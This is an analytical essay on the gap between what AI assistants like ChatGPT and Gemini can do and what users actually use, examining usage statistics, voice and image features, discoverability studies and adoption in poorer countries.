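Researchers need to measure a model's ordinary score as carefully as its best one. The ordinary score should come from prompts that typical users would write, but researchers seldom collect these. On one of the symmetry puzzles, Veo 3's best prompt beat its worst by 64 points, but that difference is not an elicitation gap, because few people would happen to write the worst prompt.

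### How much is left to find

Wiedemer and colleagues argue that any measured score is a lower bound on what the model can do, because someone may always find a better way to ask. Evidence from other kinds of task supports this. According to *Frontier Lag*, the evaluation organisation METR found that on some agentic tasks, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions. On this view, the models people already have could do a good deal more, much of it undiscovered.

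Users may still not get the results that tests show a model can produce. Veo's 78 percent comes from ten attempts, and a person who makes one video may do much worse. Sceptics can also point out that learning these tricks may not be worth the effort, because new releases soon make many of them unnecessary. Small open models no longer need the numbered regions that GPT‑4V needed on the same benchmark in 2023, and Veo went from solving few mazes to solving most of them in about half a year.

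The sceptics seem mostly right about individual tricks, but gaps keep appearing on harder tasks. In 2026, GPT needed marks in the bomb game even more than GPT‑4V had needed them for ordinary photographs. GPT‑5.5 still judged sizes poorly until it had more time to reason. The newest models probably always have some unused ability, although it may differ from what people found in previous models.

If assistants applied the known remedies automatically, users would not have to discover hidden abilities. Grok read the eye chart much better in thinking mode, so an app that switched to that mode for small print could close most of the gap between what the model can do and what ordinary use shows, without a new model.

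## Abilities that are on offer but that users do not find

Some abilities take only a button press or an ordinary request, yet many people who could use them never do. OpenAI uses the term "capability overhang" for the gap between what AI tools can do and what typical users do with them.

OpenAI published *Ending the Capability Overhang* in January 2026, when the idea of an overhang was already popular with companies that sell AI. The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* reports that OpenAI's product head, Fidji Simo, had made closing the gap the company's goal for the year, and that Microsoft's Satya Nadella had made a similar argument. The argument is convenient for these companies because it means the bottleneck is the users rather than the product.

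### How OpenAI measured the overhang

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI counted the tokens in those steps to measure how much reasoning the model did for each user. It counted only Plus subscribers, who all pay for the same models and tools, and compared the median subscriber with the one at the 95th percentile of reasoning use.

| Compared with the median Plus subscriber | Reasoning per person | Reasoning per message |
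|---|---|---|
| Subscriber at the 95th percentile | 7 times as much | Almost 3 times |
| Average OpenAI employee | 15 times as much | More than 5 times |

Dividing the first column by the second suggests that the heavy users also send more than twice as many messages, so part of the sevenfold gap exists because they use ChatGPT more often. The second row compares an average with a median, which exaggerates the difference because a few very heavy users can raise an average substantially.

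The bigger problem is that the ratio compares users with one another, not with what the models can do. It would still be seven if every subscriber used twice as much reasoning. It would also be seven if OpenAI released a far better model and nobody changed their habits, although the overhang would have grown. OpenAI acknowledges that the measure is an imperfect proxy and argues that the true gap is larger, partly because the count leaves out people on its most expensive plan.

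Reasoning tokens also measure how much reasoning the model does, not how much the user benefits. A tenant who smells gas and asks what to do may get a vital answer in a few dozen tokens, while someone optimising a fantasy football team can use thousands. In January 2026, ChatGPT's Advanced voice still ran on an older model that did not reason before answering, so a blind subscriber who talked to it all day could have been counted as a light user.

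OpenAI also reports that, of the people who had used ChatGPT Enterprise (its version for large employers) in the past month, 19 percent had never used data analysis, 14 percent had never used reasoning and 12 percent had never used search. Most had therefore tried each tool at least once, though some may never have gone back.

heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* makes the obvious objection to the 19 percent, which is that some of these people may have no data to analyse. The German news site also points out that OpenAI would profit from heavier use, and that its figures do not establish that heavier use makes anyone more productive. OpenAI relies on a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 businesses, in which people who used more of the advanced features reported saving more time. But people whose work suits AI would probably both use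 more features and save more time, even if the extra features did little for them.

### Voice and image generation across countries

OpenAI also compared more than 70 countries. Plus subscribers in the leading countries used three times as much reasoning as those in the lagging ones, and Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages. As OpenAI notes, $20 a month is a larger share of income in poorer countries, so subscribers there may be unusually keen.

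The gaps between countries were largest for the most advanced tools. The leading countries used data analysis, connected apps, the programming tool Codex and the task-performing Agent two to four times as much per person as the typical country. Use of voice, image generation and search was much more even. Tasks followed a similar pattern. People in Singapore sent more than three times as many messages about coding as people in a typical country, but for information and creative media the leading countries sent only 46 percent more.

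This gives some support to the idea that speech and images suit nearly everyone. If talking to ChatGPT required the same skills or the same sort of job as Codex does, its use should have varied about as much between countries. But use of search also varied less than use of Codex, and search needs neither a microphone nor a camera. Perhaps people everywhere use speech, image generation and search because all three are simple and have obvious uses. Image generation also differs from image input. OpenAI gave no figure for how often people send in photographs, as a tenant would need to do to get help with a broken boiler.

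Voice use could be even across countries and still be low, as it would be if 4 percent of subscribers in every country used it. A national average can also hide a large difference between a country's students and its pensioners. The comparison of tools covers only people who already pay for ChatGPT, so it leaves out people who don't use it at all because typing put them off.

### A gap, or nothing to use it for?

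The technology analyst Benedict Evans doubts that there is a gap to close. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, he calls talk of a gap "a way to avoid saying that you don't have clear product-market fit", meaning that OpenAI has not yet made something that enough people want to keep using.

Evans points out that 80 percent of ChatGPT users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or fewer than three a day on average, and that only 5 percent pay. Evans takes this to mean that most people open ChatGPT no more than about twice a week and can't think of a use for it on an ordinary day. The message figure doesn't quite show that, because 1,000 messages a year is about 19 a week, enough for a short conversation every day, and people who joined in the autumn had only a few months to send any. But it does suggest that most users don't rely on ChatGPT all day.

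Evans's point about the remedy is stronger. OpenAI hopes that giving free users better models will deepen their use, but someone who doesn't know what to ask this week may not know next week either, even with a better model. Evans thinks such users may be stuck in front of a blank screen, or that a chatbot may be the wrong product for what they want to do. Better suggestions might help users who are stuck, but not those who need a different product.

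### Why speech makes discovery harder

Discoverability is how easily a user can find out what a system can do. The dial on a washing machine lists its programmes. A chat app shows much less, but it has room for a few buttons and sample questions. A smart speaker shows nothing, so its owner has to know already what to ask for.

A smart speaker would be slow to read out a menu. Twenty suggestions of eight words each take 64 seconds to hear at a normal speaking rate, while someone scanning them on a screen for a particular word needs about 15. In *Skill Discovery in Virtual Assistants* (2018), the Microsoft researcher Ryen White described how badly spoken menus suited Amazon's Alexa, which had more than 26,000 skills (Amazon's name for voice apps) by the end of 2017. Reading out their names alone would take almost 22 hours at three seconds each.

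White had no access to Alexa's records and used searches on Microsoft's Bing instead. Over 18 months, the 100 most popular skills received two thirds of all clicks on results about skills. On average, each received about 500 times as many clicks as the average remaining skill. Popularity had almost no relation to user ratings, and White concluded that people needed help finding good skills. The evidence for this is weak, because a few hits also dominate books, songs and phone apps, which people can browse on a screen. But White's other observations don't depend on the click data. A reply such as "Sorry, I cannot do this for you right now" gives no hint of what would have worked, and emails about new features arrive at the wrong time and on the wrong device.

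Assistants built on language models have no fixed list of skills, so no menu can be complete. This also makes experimenting easier, because users can phrase a request in any words and get some sort of answer. But when a tenant asks about a boiler, for example, the answer may sound equally confident whether or not the model is reliable on boilers. The tenant therefore learns less about what the assistant can do than someone learns about a washing machine by turning its dial.

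### How people learned what Siri and Alexa could do

*Like Having a Really Bad PA* (Luger and Sellen, 2016), the best-known study of this, is small but detailed. It draws on interviews with 14 regular users of Siri, Google Now or Cortana. All but one had begun by playing with the assistant, for example by asking for jokes or looking for funny replies that its makers had hidden in it. Playing taught them how to talk to the assistant, and most went on to use it for longer, but it also gave some of them the wrong idea of what it could do. One woman was surprised that Siri "nailed the jokes" but had trouble with her other requests.

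Half of the 14 people said they did not know what their assistant could do. Some assumed it could do very little, while others felt overwhelmed. "The things it can do are so broad that I just feel lost," one said.

The two most serious users put more effort into learning to use Siri than most people would for help with everyday tasks such as making dinner. One of them, a consultant, read about Siri online, told it who his parents were and tested whether it could remind him to call his mother when he reached his father's house. The other, who advised people on care technology, bought an iPhone specifically to find ways to use Siri with clients.

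Most of the others gave the assistant between two and six chances at an important task. If it kept failing, they stopped asking and used it only for simple things like reminders. One man tried several times to book cinema tickets and then gave up. Speech recognition caused many of the failures, and four of the five women found that the assistant could not reliably understand them.

If people abandon a task after their first two attempts fail, an assistant that succeeds 70 percent of the time will lose 9 percent of them, and one that succeeds half the time will lose 25 percent. These people have no particular reason to find out if the company fixes the problem a year later. Luger and Sellen's study probably understates how often people give up, because they recruited only regular users and so missed anyone who had stopped using the assistant entirely.

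Discovery was still a problem in *Challenges and Opportunities for the Design of Smart Speakers* (2023), where nine of the 15 Alexa users said they had trouble finding out what the device could do, although they knew it had many useful abilities. Several did not know that Amazon called these abilities "skills", which made them hard to look for. Alexa suggested skills aloud after some commands, but users strongly disliked this because the suggestions held them up and often had nothing to do with what they were doing.

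A screen makes suggestions less annoying, but the suggestions still don't cover everything. *Exploring Interactions with Voice-Controlled TV* (2019) describes an interface with hints around the screen, such as "tell me about" with the name of a film. Eight participants said they liked the hints, and seven wanted a help page or manual as well. Even with the hints, one participant began a command with "Alexa" and then trailed off with "I don't know".

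#### Suggestions that fit the moment

White proposed suggesting a skill when it would be useful, and tested whether a program could work out when that was. The data came from Microsoft employees who had volunteered to try a Cortana speaker. For example, they used a soothing-sounds skill mostly at home in the evening and a productivity skill at quite different times.

In effect, the test gives the program two skills, one that a person went on to use and one that they did not, and checks whether it ranks the used one higher. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Ranking skills by general popularity was right 65 percent of the time. Adding information about the situation, such as the person's calendar and recent searches, raised this to 79 percent, and adding the person's own habits raised it to 92 percent. When someone was using a skill for the first time, the figure was still 89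 percent.

These are good predictions, but everyone in the data had found the skill without the program's help. The experiment therefore does not show that a suggestion would lead people to a skill they would otherwise have missed.

Language models should make it easier to fit a suggestion to the conversation. *Mango Mango, How to Let The Lettuce Dry Without A Spinner?* (2023), a study of a cooking assistant built on a language model, recommends ending relevant replies with a suggestion of what else to ask and how to phrase it. After helping with the lettuce, for instance, the assistant might mention that it can also adjust the dressing for six people. This is close to what annoyed the Alexa owners, but it should be less annoying if the suggestion is relevant. A 12-word suggestion still takes about five seconds to hear, so one after each of 20 replies would add more than a minute and a half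 to making dinner.

Users can ask an assistant what it can do, but the answer may be wrong. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), a study of people using assistants for programming, notes that models sometimes claim abilities they lack, and recommends explaining a system's abilities outside the chat. An app can do this on its screen, but a speaker has no separate place for the explanation. The study also warns that users tend to overestimate automated assistants. The same person may therefore expect ChatGPT to do something it can't and never think to show it a photograph.

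### The old model behind ChatGPT's voice

People who did find ChatGPT's voice mode often got a much weaker assistant than the one they could type to, and had little way of knowing that.

The confusion goes back to May 2024, when OpenAI put GPT‑4o in the ChatGPT app but held back its new voice. In *ChatGPT in “4o” mode is not running the new features yet*, Willison (2024) reported that people who had heard about the new voice saw "4o" at the top of the screen, pressed the headphone button and mistook the old cascade for it. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI added a notice to the iPhone app that the new voice was coming. Willison's explanation was that most people "don't distinguish models from features" and that nobody reads the documentation.

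OpenAI later released the new voice but did not keep its model up to date. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s voice mode just got a major upgrade* reports that when typed questions could go to GPT‑5.1, subscribers who spoke still started with GPT‑4o and dropped to the smaller GPT‑4o mini once they had used up their allowance. Free users got GPT‑4o mini from the start. Speech was supposed to attract newcomers, but most of them would presumably start on the free plan and so get the weakest model.

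The problem still existed in April 2026, when Willison (2026) wrote that one would expect a spoken assistant to be the smartest AI available, "but it really isn't". When asked for its knowledge cutoff, the voice mode gave April 2024. A model's answers about itself can be wrong, but Axios reports that OpenAI's executives acknowledged the limitation in July.

Willison was responding to Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later directed AI at Tesla. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* summarises Karpathy's argument that two groups talk past each other: people who judge AI by free or outdated models, and people who use the latest ones for professional work in programming, mathematics and research. Viral videos had shown Advanced voice getting simple questions wrong, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash. At the same time, OpenAI's best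 coding agent could work alone for an hour and reorganise an entire code base.

People who knew AI mainly through ChatGPT's voice probably underrated it, given how much worse that model did on science questions. But neither Willison nor Karpathy measured what voice users believed. Some of these users may also have been missing less than it seems, because, according to Karpathy, the fastest progress had come in areas like programming, where a computer can check the answer and businesses will pay for it. Someone who only wanted ideas for dinner would have gained less from the newest model than a programmer would.

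Some people stopped using voice because the model was weak. Willison had mostly stopped, but he went back after getting early access to GPT‑Live and talked to it for an hour while walking the dog. Most people who gave up on the old voice did not have early access and would have needed to hear about the change some other way.

Since July, ChatGPT's voice has been able to pass hard questions to a current model. In September OpenAI added GPT‑5.6 and GPT‑6 Astra to the models users can choose, depending on their plan, according to its Hungarian-titled release notes, *ChatGPT kiadási megjegyzések* (2026). Users choose the model and the amount of reasoning with the same controls as for text, so getting the best spoken answers now depends partly on finding those controls. The same update moved subscribers on Go, a paid plan below Plus, from the full GPT‑Live‑1 to the mini version.

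McNeal (2026) reports in *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month* that OpenAI plans to retire the Standard and Advanced voices on 11 December. This should end most of the confusion between the voices. But live video and screen sharing will stay on Advanced until GPT‑Live can handle them, so people who use those features will still get the old voice.

OpenAI says voice use has nearly doubled since GPT‑Live came out. That would fit with the old version having put people off, but the new voice also interrupts less, sounds more natural and got a lot of publicity, and OpenAI's figure does not separate these effects.

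### Four reasons for not using an ability

People may never use one of an assistant's abilities because they don't know about it, have tried it without success, don't have access to it or don't need it. A tenant might never have shown ChatGPT a broken boiler on live video for any of these reasons.

| Reason | The tenant's situation | What might change it |
|---|---|---|
| Not known | Has never heard that ChatGPT can watch through the camera | A suggestion at the right moment |
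| Tried and failed | Got the wrong fault code twice last winter | A better model, and news that it is better |
| Not offered | Has a plan without live video | Wider access |
| Not needed | Has a landlord who sends an engineer the same day | Nothing, and nothing needs to |

OpenAI's figures for unused tools combine these reasons, but only the first is about users not finding a tool. The fourth is a problem only for a company that wants people to use its tools more.

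Asking people why they don't use a feature would only partly separate the possible reasons. People who tried it twice and failed may say they never needed it, and those who have never heard of it can't say whether they would use it. Luger and Sellen found that less technical users tended to blame themselves when the assistant failed, so they might not report a fault in the product.

An experiment would give better evidence. Suppose a company picks users who have access to photo input but have never sent a picture of a household problem. For a random half of these users, the app suggests taking a photo when they type a question that a picture would help with, such as a description of a flashing light. The company also gives a random half of each group a stronger model for reading pictures. Two months after the suggestions stop, it counts how many people in each group send photos of household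 problems. The results might look like this, though the numbers are invented.

| | Usual model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 5% | 6% |
| Suggestion | 15% | 30% |

In this example, the suggestion alone adds 10 percentage points, which suggests that those people had not known about the feature or had not thought of it. The stronger model alone adds only one point, because people who never send a photo never see the improvement. Among people who got the suggestion, the stronger model adds 15 points, made up of people who would otherwise have tried the feature and given up. With about 150 people in each group, the experiment would have roughly a four in five chance of detecting the 10-point difference. Detecting a two-point difference would take more than 2,000 people in each group, which is still few for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

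The other 70 percent may not need the feature, or they may dislike sending pictures of their homes. The company could ask some of them to spend a few weeks keeping a diary of what went wrong in the house and how they dealt with it. Anyone who had no problems, or had a neighbour who fixed them in five minutes, did not need an assistant. To study people without access, the company could give the feature free to a random sample of them and see how many used it.

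Even without an experiment, OpenAI could learn more about why voice use has grown since July by breaking down the growth by users' past use of voice. If much of it came from people who had tried the old voice and stopped, the weak model had probably been putting them off. If it came from people who had never spoken to ChatGPT before, the publicity may have reached people who did not know they could. If it came only from existing voice users talking for longer, the new voice was more useful to them but had not helped anyone else discover the feature.

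## Whether speech and images have widened use

The claim that speech and images bring in people who would never have typed can be confirmed only by evidence of new users, not by heavier use among existing ones. Companies rarely separate the two, so most of the evidence is indirect.

### How many people speak to ChatGPT

OpenAI counted at least 150 million people a week speaking or dictating to ChatGPT in July 2026, about 15 to 17 percent of its users. The company announced at the end of that month that it had passed one billion active users, up from 900 million a week in late February, according to CTV News.

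The share has risen since then. On 2 November Adam Fry, OpenAI's head of consumer products, said that 250 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, or about 21 percent, used voice input or voice conversation, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026).

| Weekly users | July 2026 | November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | about 1,000 million | 1,200 million | +200 million |
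| Speak or dictate | 150 million | 250 million | +100 million |
| Do neither | about 850 million | 950 million | +100 million |

After the new voice came out in July, voice use grew by about two thirds, compared with a fifth for ChatGPT as a whole. Even if the extra 100 million voice users were all new to ChatGPT, they would account for only about half of its growth. They could just as well all be existing users who had tried the microphone again.

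Someone who dictates one message a week counts the same as someone who talks to ChatGPT for an hour a day. But the count probably misses people who dictate with their phone's own keyboard, because ChatGPT receives only the text.

Google's figure is much higher, with 63 percent of Gemini users talking to it out loud. One likely reason is that Gemini has been replacing Google Assistant on Android phones, so its users include people who have long asked their phones to set timers. Google also said in May 2025 that conversations in Gemini Live were on average five times as long as typed ones, which suggests that people who talk to Gemini use it more heavily, but not that more people use it. ByteDance's Doubao passed 100 million daily users at the end of 2025, according to Chinese press reports, but that total does not separate speech from typing.

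### Pictures people make and pictures they send

OpenAI's researchers use a language model to sort a million consumer requests a month by topic. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the share about images and other media rose from 2.0 percent in July 2024 to 8.8 percent in September 2026. *From asking to doing* (OpenAI, 2026) puts the share for the second quarter of 2026 at 7.8 percent worldwide and more than 10 percent in Brazil and Colombia.

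This category covers making, analysing and finding media, so it includes a request for a cartoon of the user's cat. Making pictures is probably a large part of it, since Fry said people generate 1.5 billion images a week with ChatGPT. The category may also miss some of the photographs that matter most to the argument, because the software gives each request only one label. A photo of a boiler with the question "how do I fix this?" could reasonably be labelled practical advice instead.

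The percentages are shares of messages, so they don't show how many people use pictures. If every user sent 100 messages a month, a 9 percent share could mean that each user sent nine about pictures, or that a tenth of users sent 90 each and the rest sent none.

Better evidence that ordinary people like asking questions with a camera comes from an older product, Google Lens. Released in 2017, it identifies objects, translates signs and finds products from a photo. Google said in May 2025 that more than 1.5 billion people used it every month. This supports the idea that a camera suits nearly everyone. It also means that many people who want to identify a plant already have a free tool and may see no reason to open ChatGPT.

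### The image surges of 2025

The clearest case of a picture feature bringing in new users is image generation. OpenAI published examples of GPT‑4o's image generation in May 2024 but didn't release the feature until 25 March 2025. ChatGPT could already make images with an older model, DALL·E 3, but GPT‑4o followed instructions more closely and could restyle a photograph. Within days, people were turning family photos into scenes in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli.

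On 31 March OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that ChatGPT had added a million users in the past hour. It had taken five days to reach its first million after its launch in 2022. In early April Brad Lightcap, then the company's chief operating officer, said that more than 130 million people had made over 700 million images.

That August, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said it was about to reach 700 million weekly users, up from 500 million at the end of March, and that use had quadrupled in a year (quoted in Willison, 2025). Beebom's *ChatGPT Nears 700 Million Weekly Users, That’s 9% of World Population* attributes much of the growth to image generation.

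Turley's numbers give only weak support for that. Quadrupling in a year implies about 175 million users in August 2024.

| Period | Users gained per month | Growth per month |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 to March 2025 | about 41 million | 14% |
| April to August 2025 | about 48 million | 8% |

ChatGPT gained slightly more users per month after the release than before it, but its percentage growth slowed. Any lasting effect of the surge on the number of users is hard to see in these figures. The figure for the end of March may already include several days of the surge, which would make growth look faster before the release and slower after it.

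It is also unclear how many of the newcomers stayed. Making images did become a habit, with each weekly user making an average of about 1.1 a week in the first nine days or so (700 million images in total) and 1.25 in November 2026 (based on Fry's figure of 1.5 billion). But the people making images in 2026 may not be the ones who signed up for a Ghibli portrait.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) provides the company's most relevant figures on what newcomers do. Six months after signing up, users were sending 50 percent more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many different tasks. However, the accounts date from October 2025 onwards, well after the surge, and the sample excludes anyone who sent no messages in the first 28 days. The figures also do not separate people who came for pictures from people who came for help with an essay.

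Google's Gemini app had a similar surge after Google released an image model, nicknamed Nano Banana, on 26 August 2025. People used it to turn photos of themselves into pictures of toy figurines. Josh Woodward, who runs the app, said that it had gained 23 million first-time users in about two weeks and that people had made more than 500 million images. Gemini grew from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October.

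The 23 million are about a ninth of that increase, although more people presumably came for the images after the first two weeks. Google was also giving students in several countries a free year of its paid plan, which would have attracted users even without the figurines. A monthly count also doesn't measure how long people stayed, because it includes anyone who opened the app only once in October to make a figurine.

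### When researchers decide who speaks

People who choose to talk to an assistant may differ from those who type, so comparing the two groups does not isolate the effect of speech. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to speech or text.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. One group could only type. The other two could only speak, one to a version with a neutral, professional manner and the other to a more emotionally expressive version. The researchers also assigned people to personal conversations, impersonal ones or a free choice of subject.

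The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as being unable to cut down. They found no significant effect of speech on any of these. An early version of the paper suggested that voice might reduce loneliness and dependence among light users, but the revised analysis did not support a general benefit.

With about 330 people per group, a simple comparison would probably detect a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much scores vary), but could miss a smaller one. People who chose to use the chatbot for longer had worse outcomes in every group, but the time they spent was not randomly assigned. Loneliness may lead people to talk to a chatbot more, rather than result from it.

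The trial provides little evidence on whether speech makes people use an assistant more, because the researchers asked everyone to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and the average was only slightly above that. It provides even less evidence about people who cannot type easily, since every participant had to be able to type in case they were assigned to the text group. Any trial that randomly assigns people to text or speech excludes the people for whom speech should matter most.

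#### Job interviews with an AI voice

The economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) ran a much larger experiment with people who had not sought out a chatbot. About 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines interviewed with a human recruiter, interviewed with an AI voice, or could choose between the two. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in all three groups.

Applicants the AI interviewed were 12 percent more likely to get an offer, 18 percent more likely to start the job and 17 percent more likely to be there a month later. Of those who had a choice, 78 percent picked the AI, and applicants with lower test scores were more likely to pick it. About 5 percent ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and about 7 percent more had technical problems.

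This is good evidence that most people will talk to an AI when someone puts it in front of them for a clear purpose. The applicants didn't have to discover the tool, think of a use for it or remember to come back, and a tenant with a broken boiler may drop out at any of those steps. The applicants also had a strong reason to finish, since they wanted the job. People who apply to answer customers' calls are probably more comfortable on the phone than most.

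The comparison was with a human voice, so the experiment does not show that applicants would have done worse with typed questions.

### Farmers and people without smartphones

Speech could make the most difference outside the mostly rich countries in the OECD's literacy survey, because difficulty with text is much more common there. But many people who have this difficulty are not online. The GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, estimated in 2024 that 3.1 billion people lived within reach of mobile broadband but did not use mobile internet. The main barriers included a lack of literacy and digital skills, which a better voice in the ChatGPT app might help people with limited literacy get around, and the cost of a handset, which it would not reduce.

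Long before language models, researchers were testing whether speech is easier for people with little schooling. In a usability study with 58 people in India, Indrani Medhi and colleagues (2011) compared phone interfaces that used text, spoken dialogue, or pictures with recorded sound. Participants strongly preferred the two designs without text. They completed more tasks with the pictures, but were faster and needed less help with spoken dialogue.

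Neil Patel and colleagues (2009) got a less encouraging result for speech with 45 farmers in Gujarat. All of them listened to a recorded phone menu, but some answered by speaking and others by pressing keys. Those who pressed keys completed more tasks, and their advantage was particularly clear among people with less than an eighth-grade education. A modern assistant does not need fixed spoken commands, so it should be easier to talk to than that system. Still, the study suggests that people who read poorly may not find speech easy.

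Farmer.Chat, from the non-profit Digital Green, is one of the better-documented services that use a language model. Farmers and the advisers who visit them can type or speak questions in local languages through messaging apps, and the system answers from a library of agricultural advice. A 2024 paper by its developers reported over 15,000 farmers and 300,000 questions in Kenya, India, Ethiopia and Nigeria, or about 20 each. The service reaches people very unlike the typical ChatGPT subscriber, though it still requires a phone that can run a messaging app. Some farmers get the answers through an adviser, without using the service themselves.

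The Indian government's Kisan e-Mitra has a potential audience thousands of times larger. It answers typed or spoken questions in 11 languages about a scheme that pays farmers a small income. In 2025 the government reported that it received more than 20,000 questions a day. About 97 million farmers receive the payments, so this is roughly one question a year for every 13 farmers. Most farmers who didn't use it may have had no problem with their payments. Others may have asked a neighbour or an official, or not known that the service existed.

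#### Advice over an ordinary phone

A telephone service doesn't require a smartphone. Economists Shawn Cole and Nilesh Fernando (2021) tested one in a two-year randomised study of cotton farmers in Gujarat. Some farmers could record a question and hear an agronomist's answer. Demand was high, and farmers changed where they got advice and which seeds and chemicals they used. But the study found no systematic evidence of higher yields or profits, and on average farmers were willing to pay less than the service cost to run.

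Human experts gave the advice, so the result does not show how farmers would respond to an AI. It does suggest that people with basic phones will use a spoken service if it answers questions they care about, but it also shows that heavy use does not guarantee benefit.

A language model could make such a service cheaper by saving much of the agronomists' time, but speech also costs money. OpenAI charges developers five cents a minute for GPT‑Live, so a five-minute call costs 25 cents, plus the phone company's charges and the cost of the background model. Those 25 cents are a twelfth of the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day, so someone other than the caller would probably have to pay. A cascade of smaller models may well cost less.

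In December 2024, OpenAI opened a phone line, 1‑800‑CHATGPT. People in the United States could call it from any phone, including a landline, and talk for 15 minutes a month without an account. Callers needed no app, screen or subscription, but most people in the country already had smartphones.

Voice models' trouble with telephone audio is also more serious in these services than in casual conversation, because a farmer who mishears a pesticide dose or is given the wrong one may have no written answer to check it against.

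### Blind people and Be My AI

Blind people most clearly gain something from image input that text cannot give them. Be My Eyes, a Danish company, began connecting them with sighted volunteers by video in 2015. In 2023 it added Be My AI, which used GPT‑4 to describe photographs and answer questions about them.

According to OpenAI's safety report on GPT‑4's image input, almost 200 blind and low-vision people tested the tool between March and early August 2023. By September it had 16,000 users, who asked for an average of 25,000 descriptions a day, or about 1.6 each. These users had asked to join a trial, so they were probably keener than most, but few would have kept photographing things every day if the answers had been useless.

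A blind person could already type to ChatGPT with a screen reader, software that reads out what is on a screen. With the camera, they could also ask questions that they would otherwise have had to ask a sighted person, such as which of two tins holds tomatoes. They could ask at three in the morning, or about a private letter, without involving a volunteer. This counts as wider use even if some of these people had used a chatbot before.

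Be My Eyes told its users not to rely on the tool for reading prescriptions, checking ingredients for allergens or crossing the street. In the later diary study, GPT‑4o gave wrong medicine doses and cooking times, which suggests that the first two warnings were sensible. So image input was popular with blind people before it was accurate enough for some of the tasks they most needed it for.

### Who has joined, and what else changed

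ChatGPT's users in 2026 are older than those in 2024, and a larger share are women. Rijo found this in the 24 spreadsheets of OpenAI's monthly sample.

| Share of adults' requests | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| From people aged 18 to 24 | 39.3% | 30.6% |
| From people aged 65 and over | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| From users with typically feminine first names | 42.2% | 51.8% |
| Related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |

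The share of requests from people over 65 has tripled, but only to about 2.7%, though they make up roughly 14% of the world's adults. The age figures cover only people who told ChatGPT their age, according to OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, and older people may be more or less willing than others to do that. OpenAI reports that the share of messages from people aged 35 and over rose by more than 10 percentage points in a year in France and Czechia but fell in Singapore.

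Speech may have helped here, since older people type more slowly. But the spreadsheets divide requests by age, country, subscription plan and several other things, not by whether people typed or spoke them, so they can't show how many older users speak their requests.

The timing of the rise in women's share of users is more informative, and it counts against voice as the main cause. Among users whose first names suggest a gender, 37 percent had feminine names in January 2024 and 52 percent in July 2025, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. In September 2026, users with feminine names sent 51.8 percent of requests. The last figure measures requests rather than users, but the gap seems to have closed a year before GPT‑Live, when free users who spoke to ChatGPT still got a weak model. Typically masculine names still dominate in some countries, including Pakistan, Bangladesh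 and Mali.

Education is more closely related to literacy than age or gender is. In a Pew Research Center survey from early 2025, 18 percent of American adults with no more than a high-school education had ever used ChatGPT, compared with about half of those with a degree. Among people over 65, the figure was 10 percent. By then, free users had been able to speak to ChatGPT for more than a year and send it pictures for about nine months. Access to these features had not been enough to bring the groups level, though better versions may have narrowed the gap since.

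#### Growth in poorer countries

ChatGPT has grown fastest in places where it had few users. By May 2025 it was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the richest. OpenAI reports that between July 2023 and mid-2026 the fastest relative growth was in Africa and Asia, and that more than half of active users now mainly use a language other than English.

Relative growth can make a small change look large. A country that goes from one million users to ten million has grown tenfold. One that goes from 100 million to 300 million has only tripled, but it has added more than 20 times as many users.

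OpenAI also ranks countries by messages per person, which can rise without any new users if existing users send more. In the second quarter of 2026, Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica climbed the most. All three are in Latin America, where users make and analyse more pictures than average. OpenAI says that new capabilities "command people’s attention and drive adoption", but the ranking is weak evidence that pictures caused the climb. Brazil and Colombia, the two countries OpenAI singles out for heavy picture use, are not among the three biggest climbers, and countries in Africa and Oceania also moved up.

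#### Price, better text and time

Price is at least as good an explanation as speech and images for the growth in poorer countries. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Go in India at 399 rupees a month, less than a quarter of the usual price of Plus, and that November it began giving Indian users a free year of Go. OpenAI mentions cheap access through the free and Go plans alongside its figures for less developed countries. Advertising now helps pay for the free plan, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*.

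Most ChatGPT users have never had to decide whether speech was worth paying for. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, citing Bloomberg, reports more than 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom over 100 million pay. About nine in ten therefore use it free, and a $20 monthly charge would presumably drive away far more of them than removing voice input would.

Typed conversations also improved during the same years. The languages whose share of ChatGPT users has grown most since July 2023 are Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese. People who type benefit from better writing in their language and from GPT‑4o's more efficient division of words into tokens. Some of the growth would probably have happened even if ChatGPT had not changed, because young people and programmers tend to try new software first and their parents hear about it later.

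These causes can also strengthen one another. A free plan makes it easy to try speaking, and a better model gives people a reason to do it again. It may therefore be impossible to assign speech alone a clear share of the growth, but one can still ask how many fewer people would have joined without it.

#### A comparison between languages

OpenAI could make a reasonable estimate of the effect of better voices on sign-ups from its own records. Its October update improved the voices in only some languages, including Hindi and Japanese. If speech attracts users, sign-ups should have risen more in those languages than in languages whose voices stayed the same. For example, if sign-ups rose by 12 percent in Japanese and 9 percent in the comparison languages over the following two months, the better voice would account for about three percentage points of the Japanese increase. This assumes that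 sign-ups in these languages had been growing at similar rates before the update.

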